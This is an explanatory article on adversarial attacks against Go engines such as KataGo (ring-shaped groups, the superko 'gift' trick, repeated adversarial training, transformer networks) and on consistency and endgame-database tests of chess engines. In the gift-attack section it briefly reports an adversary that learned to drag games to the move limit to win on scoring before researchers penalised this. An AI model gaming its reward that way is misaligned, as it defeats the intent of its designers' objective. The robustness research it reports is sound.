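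Wu ran Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero, on test positions, and all three badly misjudged ring-shaped groups. He thought the win rates against those programs were low mainly because nobody had trained an adversary against them. Programs also differ in which of several good moves they prefer, so one may happen to disrupt the encirclement. Pelrine's wins against Leela Zero show that a flexible attacker can exploit this error. Other players have since beaten ELF, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt with the same strategy.

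### Counting around a ring

Wu's explanation is that the network counts a ring's liberties and eyes more than once. As with ladders, a convolutional network can pass information only between neighbouring points, so it has to add up a large group's liberties along the stones. A simple way to do this is to pass a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's own liberties along the way.

Number the stones in a chain and let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties that stone $i$ contributes, with each liberty assigned to one stone. After $t$ steps, the count at stone $i$ is

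$$\ell_i + \sum_{j=1}^{t}\bigl(\ell_{i-j} + \ell_{i+j}\bigr).$$

The sums stop at the ends of a straight row, but in a ring they keep going around and adding the same stones again.

Take 20 black stones with five liberties, next to stones 3, 7, 10, 15 and 19. As a ring, the stones could outline a 6 by 6 square with room for a white group inside. This is the count at stone 1:

| Steps | Stones in a row | Stones in a ring |
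|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 20 | 5 | 10 |
| 40 | 5 | 20 |

The row's liberty count stays correct once it reaches the right answer, but the ring's count is right after 10 steps and then keeps growing, by five in each direction on every lap. Information can travel up to 80 points through a 40-block network, enough for four laps. If White's surrounding stones have eight liberties, Black is losing the race five to eight, but a network with a count of 10 or 20 for the ring would evaluate the race as won for Black.

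The error is worse when the ring has one real eye. A network that counts that eye once in each direction around the ring gets two, and a group with two eyes is safe even when surrounded. The network may therefore leave the group undefended, however many liberties the opponent fills.

KataGo's liberty inputs stop at three, so they do not help it count five. The decisive mistake usually comes more than three moves before the capture, so by the time the ring is down to three liberties, it is often too late to save it.

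A correct method would have to remember which stones it had already counted. Wu compares the faulty one to a common programming mistake, in which code that moves through connected points doesn't record where it has been, so it works on branching structures but fails on loops. The correct method takes more of the neural network's capacity, and self-play gives little reward for learning it. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in question arise in fewer than 0.1 percent of games. Even then, the faulty method often gives the right answer by luck. An eye that would be false in an ordinary group can be real in a ring, because the stones on either side of it also connect around the rest of the ring.

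Small rings cause no trouble. The stones around a single-point eye also form a ring, but a few network layers can span it, and such rings appear in practically every game.

If KataGo overcounts every ring, it will overrate its opponent's rings as well as its own. In the *Potential rank inflation on OGS* thread, one player noticed that KataGo also failed to kill the adversary's rings, and instead started a complicated ko or played elsewhere.

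### Is the ring really the cause?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* questions whether Wu's account is complete. KataGo correctly solves simpler problems in which a group has interior liberties, so interior liberties alone cannot explain its errors.

Wu replied that this supported his view. He argued that the ring must be what matters, because KataGo handles interior liberties when there is no large ring and fails when there is one. He had also edited positions that KataGo misjudged so that the surrounding stones still enclosed the inner group but no longer connected back to themselves, and KataGo then judged them correctly. When the ring was intact, KataGo still misjudged the position, whether most of the liberties lay outside the ring or were shared with the inner group.

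Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with pairs of positions. For one pair, they changed the colour of a single stone in a position from a game Pelrine played against KataGo. This broke the ring but changed the score by at most a point, and it didn't change the best move or the fate of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

These edits are good evidence that the ring causes the error. They are weaker evidence for double counting, because a network could fail on rings for another reason, such as treating any group that surrounds another as the stronger one in some rare shapes. Wu said he was over 70 percent confident that his account was broadly right, but had no direct confirmation of the counting method.

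Wu was less sure how far convolutions were to blame. In 2023 he said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. A transformer-based program that the team later trained was also vulnerable, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. The weakness therefore does not require convolutions, which pass messages between neighbouring points, although they may still explain how KataGo's version arose. Rings are scarce in self-play for both kinds of network. In a 2024 comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu stressed this part of the explanation, saying that what networks learn from the many ordinary capturing races does not seem to carry over well enough to races that involve a ring.

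### Looking inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for where in KataGo's network the misjudgement arises by comparing its internal numbers on pairs of nearly identical boards, only one of which contained a complete ring. One pair was hand-made, another came from Pelrine's game, and a third, in which the ring was still safe, came from one of the adversary's games. As a control, they used a pair in which the ring was broken on both boards.

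In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly across the whole board between the ring and the broken ring. Earlier layers had no comparable differences. The same channels stood out in all three pairs, though less strongly when the ring was safe, and did not stand out in the control. They also differed between the KataGo that lost to the adversary and a later version that had trained on some ring positions.

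The researchers do not claim that the error starts in layer 26. The two networks began to diverge around layer 16, and more clearly from layer 21, so these channels may only carry the result of an earlier mistake. Alternatively, the channels may respond to how well KataGo is doing overall. In the first two pairs, its evaluation changed sharply when the ring broke, and any channel that tracks the evaluation would have changed with it. The third pair is some evidence against this, because KataGo was winning on both boards and the channels still differed.

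The study used only four pairs of boards and observed the channels without altering them. Activation patching, which Du used on Leela Zero's ladder channel, would show whether these channels cause the misjudgement, but telling whether the network was counting liberties at all would take a more detailed analysis.

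## Attempts to repair the ring-shaped-group weakness, 2022 to 2026

Wang and colleagues stopped the pass attack with a short hand-coded rule. Nobody has found a comparable rule for ring-shaped groups, so the repairs since 2022 have changed the network's training games or its design. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three such repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Several members of that team, including Pelrine, Wang and Gleave, had worked on the original attack.

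An engine that beats an old adversary may have learned only that adversary's habits. The researchers therefore trained new adversaries against each repaired engine, and they proposed three measures of how well a repair works:

- whether the engine still makes losing mistakes that a person of ordinary skill would avoid,
- how much computing an attacker needs to beat it, as a share of the computing that went into training the engine,
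- how quickly extra search removes the losses.

A natural ceiling for the second measure is 100 percent, because anyone who repeats the engine's whole training gets a copy that wins half its games against the engine. An adversary that wins more than half with a tenth of that training has found a way to win that takes less training than learning to play well.

### Training on ring positions

From December 2022, KataGo started 0.08 percent of its self-play training games from hand-written ring positions based on the original adversary's games. As Go players online found rings that KataGo still misjudged, Wu added more positions, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

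Against the original adversary this worked. By May 2023 KataGo's network won 1,882 of 2,000 games against it without any search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. But when Wang and colleagues continued the adversary's training against this network, it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise on two later networks:

| KataGo network | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the network's | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
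|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 13% | 47% | not reported |
| December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% |

Each row has a different adversary, so the rising win rates do not mean that KataGo was getting worse. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network also won 35 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained against the December 2023 network itself. The earlier figures therefore understate how weak those networks were. The figure in the last row may also be too low, because the researchers stopped training that adversary while its win rate was still rising.

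In February 2024, between the last two networks, Wu added positions from the December 2023 attack to KataGo's training. That attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 percent. The researchers then beat the new network by training the May 2023 adversary for only 293 more GPU-days. It made larger, more oblong rings than before. In a typical game it outlined a wide group in the centre, played elsewhere for more than fifty moves, and only then began to surround KataGo's stones.

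The training narrowed the attack. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, which suggests that most other shapes had stopped working. The undefended KataGo had lost 97 percent of its games at 4,096 visits.

Pelrine also had more trouble beating the repaired engine by hand. He failed more than 20 times before beating the December 2023 network at 512 visits with the narrow attack. KataGo kept responding to the danger in time, so he arranged for its last chance to save the ring to come while he was capturing a smaller group attached to the ring. He threatened the smaller group, KataGo gave it up and played elsewhere, and while capturing it he filled another of the ring's liberties. KataGo could still have saved the ring by capturing part of the group inside it, but played elsewhere again. The attack with larger rings was easier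 for him, and he won with it at 4,096 visits on his third try.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether KataGo had weaknesses unrelated to rings. They trained another adversary against the December 2023 network, starting from a snapshot of the original adversary saved before it had learned to build rings. The new adversary learned a trick based on the superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

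Go players call the pattern "sending two, returning one." It involves three points in a row, with a KataGo stone on the middle point. The adversary's stones surround the left and middle points, and KataGo's stones surround the right point.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gift | empty | KataGo | empty |
| KataGo adds a stone on the left | KataGo | KataGo | empty |
| The adversary plays on the right and captures both | empty | empty | adversary |
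| KataGo tries to recapture from the middle | empty | KataGo | empty |

The last row is identical to the first, so the recapture is illegal. The adversary fills the middle point on its next turn, and the left point becomes an eye. If the adversary's group already had one eye, it now has two and cannot be captured. If KataGo had not added the stone, it could have kept the left point from becoming a real eye, and the group would have died.

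KataGo can escape by first making a threat elsewhere that the adversary must answer. This changes the board and makes the recapture legal, so an attacker has to leave KataGo few such threats. Some rule sets use a milder superko rule, which forbids a repeated position only if the same player is to move. Under that rule KataGo could recapture at once, but it would still have gained nothing by giving the two stones away.

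In a sample game on *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 percent by move 24. It first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, when the gift was still harmless, and repeated the offer several times. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, so a gift there would now save the adversary's whole group. KataGo made that gift at move 344, and the group was alive three moves later. The same thing happened on the left side from move 366, and the adversary won by 10.5 points.

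This adversary won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, well above the roughly 64 visits at which the researchers estimate that the network surpasses the best humans. Its training used 6 percent as much compute as KataGo's. Partway through training, it learned to prolong games with long ko fights until they reached the limit of 900 moves, where the program scored the unfinished board. The researchers suspected that it might learn to win on positions it would lose if play continued. They began counting such games as losses for the adversary, and the share that reached the limit fell from 59 to 22 percent. When they made the penalty heavier than the worst ordinary defeat, the share fell to zero.

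KataGo's network has an input that marks the moves superko currently forbids, but no move is forbidden yet when KataGo offers the gift. Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions did not change when he switched superko rules. The shape also occurs in ordinary games, where the stones are usually played in a different order and the gift does no harm. He suspects the network learned that the shape is safe and never learned the exception.

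More search largely prevents the gift attack, because the damage appears within three moves. Pelrine reproduced it only against KataGo without search, and several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the stones. After Wu added gift positions to KataGo's training, the adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's training used a fixed list of positions and addressed each new attack only after someone had found it. Tseng and colleagues tried to get ahead of the attackers by training KataGo and its adversary in turn. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until its win rate levelled off, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. They did this nine times, starting from the 2022 network and the original ring adversary.

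During each defence, 18 percent of the games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. This was far more than KataGo's few tenths of a percent, and the researchers accepted some loss of general strength to train this way. Over the whole experiment, attacking took 18 times as much computing as defending, which limited the number of rounds.

KataGo learned to beat each adversary quickly, usually winning more than 95 percent of games at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100 percent. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because the games against them stayed in its training data. The adversaries kept beating older versions of KataGo.

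The ninth adversary won 59 percent of games against the ninth KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. Its total training used 26 percent as much compute as KataGo's, including all the earlier rounds on both sides. All nine adversaries attacked rings, but the rings differed in size, location and the group inside them. A person would defend against all of them the same way, by capturing the group inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties, but KataGo had to learn each variation separately.

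The repaired KataGo did better against adversaries that had not taken part in the nine rounds, at least when it searched more. One adversary started from the snapshot saved before rings appeared, and its training took 5 percent as much compute as KataGo's. It learned to build a long ring while leaving many of its own stones in atari. In the decisive position, KataGo filled its own last liberty instead of making one of several available captures. This adversary won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. Another, which started from the finished ring adversary, won 91 percent at 512 visits but also failed at higher visits. The original adversary had improved much faster against the undefended KataGo at high visits, so the nine rounds made the engine harder to attack.

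The repair also made the network weaker overall. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 network won 66 percent of games against the repaired one, a gap of about 115 Elo points. Wu is unlikely to accept that loss for KataGo's main network, whose users mostly want it to play well against ordinary opponents.

### Networks with transformer layers

Every engine known to lose to the ring attack used a convolutional network, although this is only probable for the Chinese programs Golaxy and FineArt, which are not public. Wu had suggested that convolutions might lead a network to count a ring's liberties repeatedly. Tseng and colleagues tested whether the weakness depends on convolutions by training a Go engine with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition that uses transformer layers throughout. They kept the rest of KataGo's training method, including self-play.

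The transformer engine had 16 layers and was much weaker than KataGo. It came close to the best human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original ring adversary, after 409 more GPU-days of training, beat it in 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. Without that training, the adversary won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. Novices beat this adversary, so it must have won even that small share by exploiting a similar error. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, and Pelrine beat it by hand.

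This shows that the error can occur without convolution, though convolution could still make it worse. The researchers leave open the possibility that a much larger transformer would avoid it. Their transformer had trained for 563 GPU-days, about 3 percent of the computing behind the 2022 KataGo, so some of its mistakes may have come from too little training. They also did not train a convolutional network with the same amount of computing and attack it in the same way, which would have shown how much the design mattered.

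Ju and colleagues made such a comparison between the convolutional and mixed networks from their ladder test, which had learned from the same human games. They took 24 of the original adversary's games against KataGo and had each network predict who would own the stones in the ring at the end, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. If the error were the same on every stone, the convolutional network would be off by about 1.6, enough to give the ring to the wrong player, and the mixed network by about 1.0, which amounts to calling the ring undecided.

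The adversary then played 30 games from each of the 24 positions, with a ring already on the board. It beat the convolutional network in 70.4 percent of games and the mixed network in 23.9 percent, so transformer blocks can help a good deal when the training data are the same. But nobody trained a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's record with the old adversary shows that a win rate against a fixed attack may be a poor guide to how a network will do against the next one.

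### The dispute over causes

After the transformer result, Tseng and colleagues named self-play as a likely remaining cause. An engine trained only against copies of itself is unlikely to explore strategies the copies would never try, and it can learn a way of judging groups that fails on rings. They suggested training against a varied population of opponents, as some programs for other games do, but did not test this in Go.

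Results from the convolutional network in Ju and colleagues' study weaken the case that self-play itself causes the problem. The network learned from games between strong humans, yet it still lost most of its games from ring positions. Some of those losses may reflect general weakness, since the network was small. But human experts also seldom build large contested rings, so both kinds of training provide few examples of them.

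Another proposal came from the commenter gwern, who wrote in the discussion of *Beyond the Board* that the transformer result had changed his mind about convolutions. He thought the newer attacks looked more like a horizon problem, in which the adversary puts the collapse too many moves ahead for the network to detect. This fits part of the evidence, since deeper traps defeat engines that search more, and an engine at high visits avoids many of them.

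The horizon effect fits the gift attack badly, because the loss is complete three moves after the mistake. It also doesn't explain why distance should matter more for rings than for other groups. Breaking the ring was enough to remove the misjudgement in the positions Wu edited for his reply to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. The horizon effect can explain why search corrects the error so slowly, but the network's judgement is already wrong before search begins.

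Wu now puts the emphasis on variety. In a conversation on the podcast All Things Go, which Go Magic published as an edited article, he lists what can decide a capturing race:

- how many liberties each group has, and whether the groups share them,
- whether the attacker must make a preparatory move before filling a liberty,
- whether a group has an eye, and how large it is,
- whether there is a ko,
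- whether three or four groups are fighting at once.

Suppose, for illustration, that a ring has 1 to 10 outside liberties and 0 to 5 shared ones, the group inside has 1 to 10, the stones around the ring have 1 to 10, and the ring has no eye, a small one or a large one. That makes 18,000 combinations, ignoring the ring's size and any ko. Volunteers uploaded 407,608 training games to KataGo in one week in late 2026. At the original share of 0.08 percent, about 330 of those games would start from ring positions. Starting one game from each combination would take more than a year at that rate.

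Ordinary capturing races vary just as much, but KataGo plays them constantly. In Wu's view, each adversary settles on the first one or two gaps it finds in KataGo's knowledge of rings. This fits what Tseng and colleagues saw, which was that each new round of training fixed the weakness for one kind of ring and the next adversary found another.

The number of combinations cannot be the whole explanation, because people do not need to learn them one by one. Once told that a ring can be captured like any other group, a player can usually count its liberties in the normal way. Wu makes the same comparison and concludes that networks rely much more than people do on having seen enough examples. Why networks do not learn the general rule is still unknown, and the experiments on network design and training data provide only indirect evidence.

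Because defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually fix the weakness, if someone finds a faster way to generate them. Wu expects that there will always be some arrangement in which the ring is large enough and the other conditions are also met. The evidence so far is too limited to show who is right, since there were only nine rounds and each started from the previous adversary's strategy.

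### KataGo in 2026

In the podcast conversation, which Go Magic published around March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that nobody knows how to make a network reliable on such positions.

There is no recent measurement of how often a new adversary would win. The latest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo began releasing stronger networks with a larger design that month, but the researchers' software could not run them without extra work.

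KataGo has since changed its design more fundamentally by adding support for transformer networks in version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026. According to KataGo's training log, these networks are stronger and more efficient than all its earlier ones, though a September entry said that training problems were probably still holding them back. By late 2026 the strongest network on KataGo's training site was a transformer. The ratings in the log are based on games against other KataGo networks. There is no mention in the log of a test on ring positions, and nobody seems to have published one.

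Earlier experiments suggest different answers about whether KataGo's transformers share the weakness. Ju and colleagues' mixed network lost far fewer games from ring positions, but Tseng and colleagues' transformer still lost heavily once the adversary had trained against it. KataGo's transformers are much stronger than either of those networks. Training an adversary against them would test this directly. The researchers' 293 GPU-days for the May 2024 network give a rough idea of the computing time needed, although a larger network takes longer to run.

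Some strong players believe the weakness is still there. Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". His remarks appear in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), which a media account posted on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in August. By his account, researchers first used a very weak program to beat a strong one, and people then found they could do it too. The human plays confusing moves, the engine follows along, and it slowly loses. He said people could win this way even after giving the engine nine stones, and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo had he known about it.

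His description matches the ring attack, including the weak program and the nine stones, although the article does not mention rings. Without an engine version or any games, the article is not evidence about KataGo's 2026 networks. "Playing dumb" makes the method sound easier than it is, since Pelrine's games took careful preparation. The claim about AlphaGo is plausible because so many similar programs have lost to the attack, but DeepMind never released AlphaGo and nobody has tested it.

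### Shin Jin-seo's match

A month before that article, Shin Jin-seo had beaten KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. He planned to avoid fighting and protect that lead. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, reports that Shin had said beforehand that people cannot beat an engine in an even game, and that three stones would have given him the advantage.

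The plan failed in the first game. KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to his corner. He thought it might have lost KataGo a point, but it made a month of preparation useless. He fell behind during a fight at the bottom of the board, when he tried to split two of KataGo's groups with his 103rd move, and he resigned after 245 moves.

In the second game Shin chose a long, well-known corner sequence. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that the sequence settled about a quarter of the board in 53 moves, leaving KataGo less room to create complications. On move 102 he cut KataGo's large central group in two and won the resulting fight. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* describes the cut as the move that secured his advantage. He won the game by 4.5 points after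 290 moves. In the third game he concentrated on territory and won by 11.5 points.

None of these accounts describes a ring or any other position that KataGo misjudged, and the scores are also evidence against a blind spot. When the ring adversary wins, KataGo usually rates its own win as almost certain until just before the capture, and then loses by a large margin. In Shin's two wins, the broadcast analysis showed him ahead throughout. His lead shrank from about 18 points to 4.5 in one game and to 11.5 in the other. KataGo outplayed him overall, but not by enough to make up for the handicap.

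Shin did name a weakness. The Korea Times quoted him as saying that the engine seemed too perfect, because it does not take desperate risks even when it is behind. KataGo avoids such risks because its search assumes that the opponent will find replies about as good as its own, so it rates a trap that a human might miss as a bad move. This can help a handicap player who is already ahead, even though KataGo's scores may be entirely correct.

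Shin, the best player in the world, took a two-stone handicap against KataGo and lost one game in three. He said afterwards that he still could not be confident of beating it consistently with two stones. Pelrine, an amateur, had beaten an older KataGo-based bot while giving it nine stones.

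## Tests that find misjudged positions without playing a match

A match reveals an engine's errors only in the positions that the players reach. KataGo had been in wide use for three years before anyone exploited its misjudgement of rings. Testing positions directly might find such errors sooner, but for most positions nobody knows the true value. Testers can use a stronger engine's evaluation instead, unless the engine under test is already the strongest one available.

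Researchers can find positions that an engine misjudges by comparing its scores for positions that must have the same value, checking its moves against databases of solved endgames, altering a position without changing who is winning, or training an opponent to beat the engine.

### Consistency checks

A tester can swap the colours of all the pieces in a chess position, flip the board so that the pawns still advance the right way, and give the move to the other side. The player to move then has exactly the same chances as before. An engine that scores the two positions differently must be wrong about at least one of them, even if nobody can tell which.

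Let $e(x) = s(x) - v(x)$ be the error in the engine's score for position $x$. If $x$ and $x'$ have the same true value, then

$$s(x) - s(x') = e(x) - e(x').$$

If the engine's scores for the two positions differ by 0.6, at least one score is off by 0.3 or more. If the engine makes the same error on both positions, the errors cancel and the check misses them.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied four such checks to Leela Chess Zero:

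- **Swapped colours**, as described above.
- **Forced move.** When a player has only one legal move, the position before it and the position after it must have the same value.
- **Recommended move.** The engine's score should stay about the same after it plays the move it considers best.
- **Turned board.** Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.

They ran the first three checks on 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. For the last check, they generated 200,000 random positions with eight pieces, the same four for each side. Leela searched 400 positions before giving each score. They then tested Stockfish 15.1, which searched about 81,000 positions per score to roughly match Leela's strength in games between them. Scores run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, so a difference of 1 separates a draw from a win.

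| Check | Leela, differences above 0.25 | Leela, above 0.5 | Stockfish, above 0.25 | Stockfish, above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped colours | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| Forced move | 0.05% | 0.01% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Recommended move | 0.2% | 0.03% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Turned board | 0.6% | 0.09% | 3.6% | 1.8% |

Stockfish looks much worse, but the two engines' figures are not directly comparable. Leela gives a score of exactly 1 only when it has found a forced checkmate, while Stockfish's conversion from centipawns gives 1 to any position evaluated as won with enough confidence, which widens the differences between its scores. Leela's result with swapped colours is probably near-perfect because its network takes in the board from the side of the player to move, so both positions give it almost the same input.

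Some of the rare contradictions were serious. In one master game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, it gave Black a 0 percent chance because White could play for checkmate. The 68 percent may have been reasonable if Black had a better move, so the recommended-move check can fail because of a bad recommendation as well as a bad score.

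More search reduced the number of contradictions, but slowly. Without search, Leela's score changed by more than 0.5 after its own recommended move in 3.2 percent of positions. The share fell to 0.03 percent with 400 positions searched and to under 0.01 percent with 1,600. Going from 400 to 3,200 cut the number of contradictions by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on their size, or 1.4 to 1.9 for each doubling of the search.

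The Stockfish tests also suggest that searching more positions makes an engine contradict itself a good deal less often. With its old hand-written evaluation function, Stockfish needed 4.1 million positions per score to match Leela's strength, and it contradicted itself less often than the neural version with 81,000. When Fluri and colleagues cut the hand-written version to 81,000 as well, it did about as badly as the neural version on two of the checks and worse on the other two.

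They also deliberately searched for contradictions. A program took 1,000 random boards without pawns, kept those whose scores changed most when rotated 180 degrees, and moved and swapped pieces on them to make new boards, repeating this for up to 20 generations. With Leela searching 1,600 positions, the scores differed by more than 0.5 for 0.2 to 0.5 percent of the boards in three runs, compared with 0.05 percent of random boards. Because the program selects for contradictions, these percentages do not estimate how often Leela misjudges positions in ordinary play.

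### Why Stockfish contradicts itself

Manuel Méndez and colleagues reported in 2023 that Stockfish 15 often scored related positions inconsistently at depth 10. Software engineers call checks for this kind of inconsistency metamorphic testing. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025) and got nearly the same result. In 10.5 percent of the positions, the scores before and after swapping colours differed by more than a pawn, and either favoured different sides or differed more than threefold.

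Many of those positions were random arrangements of pieces or checkmate problems. When the researchers kept only positions from real games, the share fell to about 1 percent. On 21,000 positions from Lichess games, with Stockfish searching to depth 20, its evaluations of a position and its left-right reflection almost never differed by more than 30 centipawns.

Depth alone did not explain the improvement. On the original mixture of positions, searching to depth 15 or 20 raised the rate of contradictions with swapped colours by about 7 percentage points on average. Contradictions could also appear at one depth and disappear at the next. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish at depth 20 scored one side 0.66 pawns ahead, but 2.17 pawns ahead after the colours were swapped. The two scores roughly agreed at depths 19 and 21, and at every depth from 25 to 30. Stockfish also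 searched 200 game positions for up to 15 minutes each, and in every one the contradictions stopped at some depth.

The researchers traced most of the contradictions to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. The order depends on which squares the pieces stand on, so reflecting a position changes it. At the start of a search, Stockfish has little other information to guide it, and the order affects which lines it cuts short, as it did in Plaskett's puzzle. The researchers changed the code so that a position and its copy had matching orders. At depth 10, this eliminated 95 percent of the differences on random positions and 64 percent on Lichess positions. At depth 20, it eliminated only 10 percent and 5 percent, respectively, although it reduced about half of the differences to below 0.4. In most of the large differences that remained, Stockfish had found a forced checkmate in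 one position and missed it in the other.

Martin and colleagues call the behaviour a feature. Making the order independent of reflection would take computing time and not make Stockfish stronger. The contradictions are still errors, but they are hard for an opponent to exploit because they can favour either side and shrink as the engine searches deeper.

Consistency checks are much worse at finding the errors that an opponent could aim for, because an engine could pass every check while misjudging a whole type of position in the same way. Stockfish's score of +7 for Leela's fortress would pass every check that applies to it. The side with extra material would still be about +7 ahead with the colours swapped, and still +7 ahead after any recommended move. The same is true of the Penrose positions, and of a ring that KataGo rates as safe whichever way the board is turned.

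### Endgame databases

Endgame databases give the exact result with perfect play for chess positions with up to seven pieces. This is the only setting in which a researcher can look up a position's true value.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, University of Alberta, 2023) tested both engines on about 18 million positions. It used every position in four endings with three pieces and seven with four, and a 1 percent sample from six endings with five pieces. The engine always moved from a winning or drawn position. A move counted as a mistake if it threw away a win or turned a draw into a loss.

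Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47 percent of the won positions and 1.67 percent of the drawn ones. Leela did so in 1.32 and 1.07 percent. The rates varied a good deal between endings:

| Ending | Result with perfect play | Stockfish's mistakes | Leela's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against rook | win | 0.96% | 0.8% |
| Queen against rook | draw | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Rook against pawn | win | 3.56% | 1.17% |
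| Rook against pawn | draw | 4.12% | 3.14% |
| Queen and rook against pawn | win | 0.26% | 1.14% |
| Queen and rook against pawn | draw | 0.54% | 3.44% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn | win | 4.34% | 3.36% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn | draw | 7.5% | 3.55% |

The researchers then picked four groups of positions where the two engines' results had differed significantly, and let the engines search up to 400 positions before each move. Both made far fewer mistakes, and Leela kept its lead.

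Stockfish has no policy network, so its figures from a test of "policy" without search are harder to interpret. The researchers also set it to an Elo rating of 2850, the highest its strength setting then offered. That setting gives people an easier opponent by making Stockfish choose weaker moves on purpose, so some of its mistakes may not reflect its judgement.

Because a database covers every position in an ending, researchers can sort an engine's mistakes by any feature they can describe. Sadmine and colleagues did this for endings in which the weaker side has only a pawn, comparing positions where the pawn was under attack with positions where it was safe. With queen and rook against pawn, Stockfish made 2,388 mistakes in won positions. The pawn was under attack in 87 percent of those, compared with 57.5 percent of the positions that Stockfish played correctly. These figures imply a mistake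 rate of 0.39 percent when the pawn was under attack and 0.08 percent when it was safe.

Leela did not show this pattern in that ending, and Stockfish did not show it in the seven others. In six of those, Stockfish's mistakes were less common when the pawn was under attack, and in the seventh there was little difference. The researchers did not find out why queen and rook were an exception. The result is based on thousands of positions, but many differ by only a square or two, so they are not independent evidence.

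The study counted wrong moves and did not compare the engines' scores with the true values, so it could not directly show systematic misvaluation. An engine can score a drawn position as won and still play correctly, as engines do in Penrose's position. A researcher could use the databases to measure misvaluation directly, for example by taking every drawn position in which one side is a rook ahead, subtracting the true value from the engine's score, and averaging the results. None of the other three methods supplies the exact values needed for this.

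These databases cover chess positions with at most seven pieces, but nearly all the positions in which people have exploited an engine have far more. No such database exists for Go on the full board. Chess engines can also consult the databases while they play, which removes these errors from real games.

### Adding stones to a Go position

In Go, a stone placed deep inside territory that one side already controls usually changes nothing. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, used such stones to look for engine blunders. They took positions from recorded games and added either one stone or one of each colour, without changing whose turn it was. If an engine played well in the original position and badly in the altered one, it had made a mistake that a person could recognise by comparing the two boards.

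Someone still has to confirm that the added stones do no harm, and for this the researchers used an examiner, the 40-block KataGo with 800 visits. An altered position counted as a success only if it met these conditions:

- The examiner's estimate of the winning chances changed by no more than 0.1 when the stones were added.
- The engine under test was within 0.15 of the examiner on the original position.
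- On the altered position, the engine's estimate was off by at least 0.5 (a "value attack"), or its move threw away at least 0.5 (a "policy attack"). Some tests required 0.7.

The examiner could also misjudge the altered position, especially when the engine under test was also KataGo, so the researchers made the examiner consider the best move from the original position before giving its estimate.

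Each game yielded about 600,000 altered positions on average, too many for the examiner to check, but a simple inequality filtered out more than 99 percent of them. Suppose the examiner scores the original position at 0.80. If the stones change nothing important, it scores the altered position at 0.90 at most. The engine's score must then be 0.40 or less to be too low by 0.5, so the program can skip the examiner for every altered position that the engine scores between 0.40 and 0.80. The same reasoning applies to scores that are too high.

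The researchers tested four programs without search on 99 games. With two added stones and a threshold of 0.5, they found a successful value attack in at least 98 percent of games against each program, and a successful policy attack in 92 to 97 percent. They then gave KataGo some search on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself:

| KataGo's visits | Games with a successful value attack | Games with a successful policy attack |
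|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

The table counts a game as a success if the program found at least one blunder anywhere in it. With 50 visits, the program examined around 90,000 altered positions per game to get the policy result. Most added stones therefore did not make KataGo blunder, and the table does not measure how often it did.

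The mistakes were often obvious to people. Three amateurs agreed that the added stones were meaningless in all 100 examples they looked at, quickly in 90 percent of them and after a longer discussion in the rest. When they also saw KataGo's original move, they recognised the new one as a losing mistake in every example where KataGo played without search, but in only 70 percent of those where it used search, because search helped it avoid the crudest errors.

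Wang and colleagues object that these positions would not arise in play, because the attacker has to choose one of KataGo's own moves. They add that KataGo's network also takes recent moves as input, and the altered history implies that KataGo has just wasted a turn.

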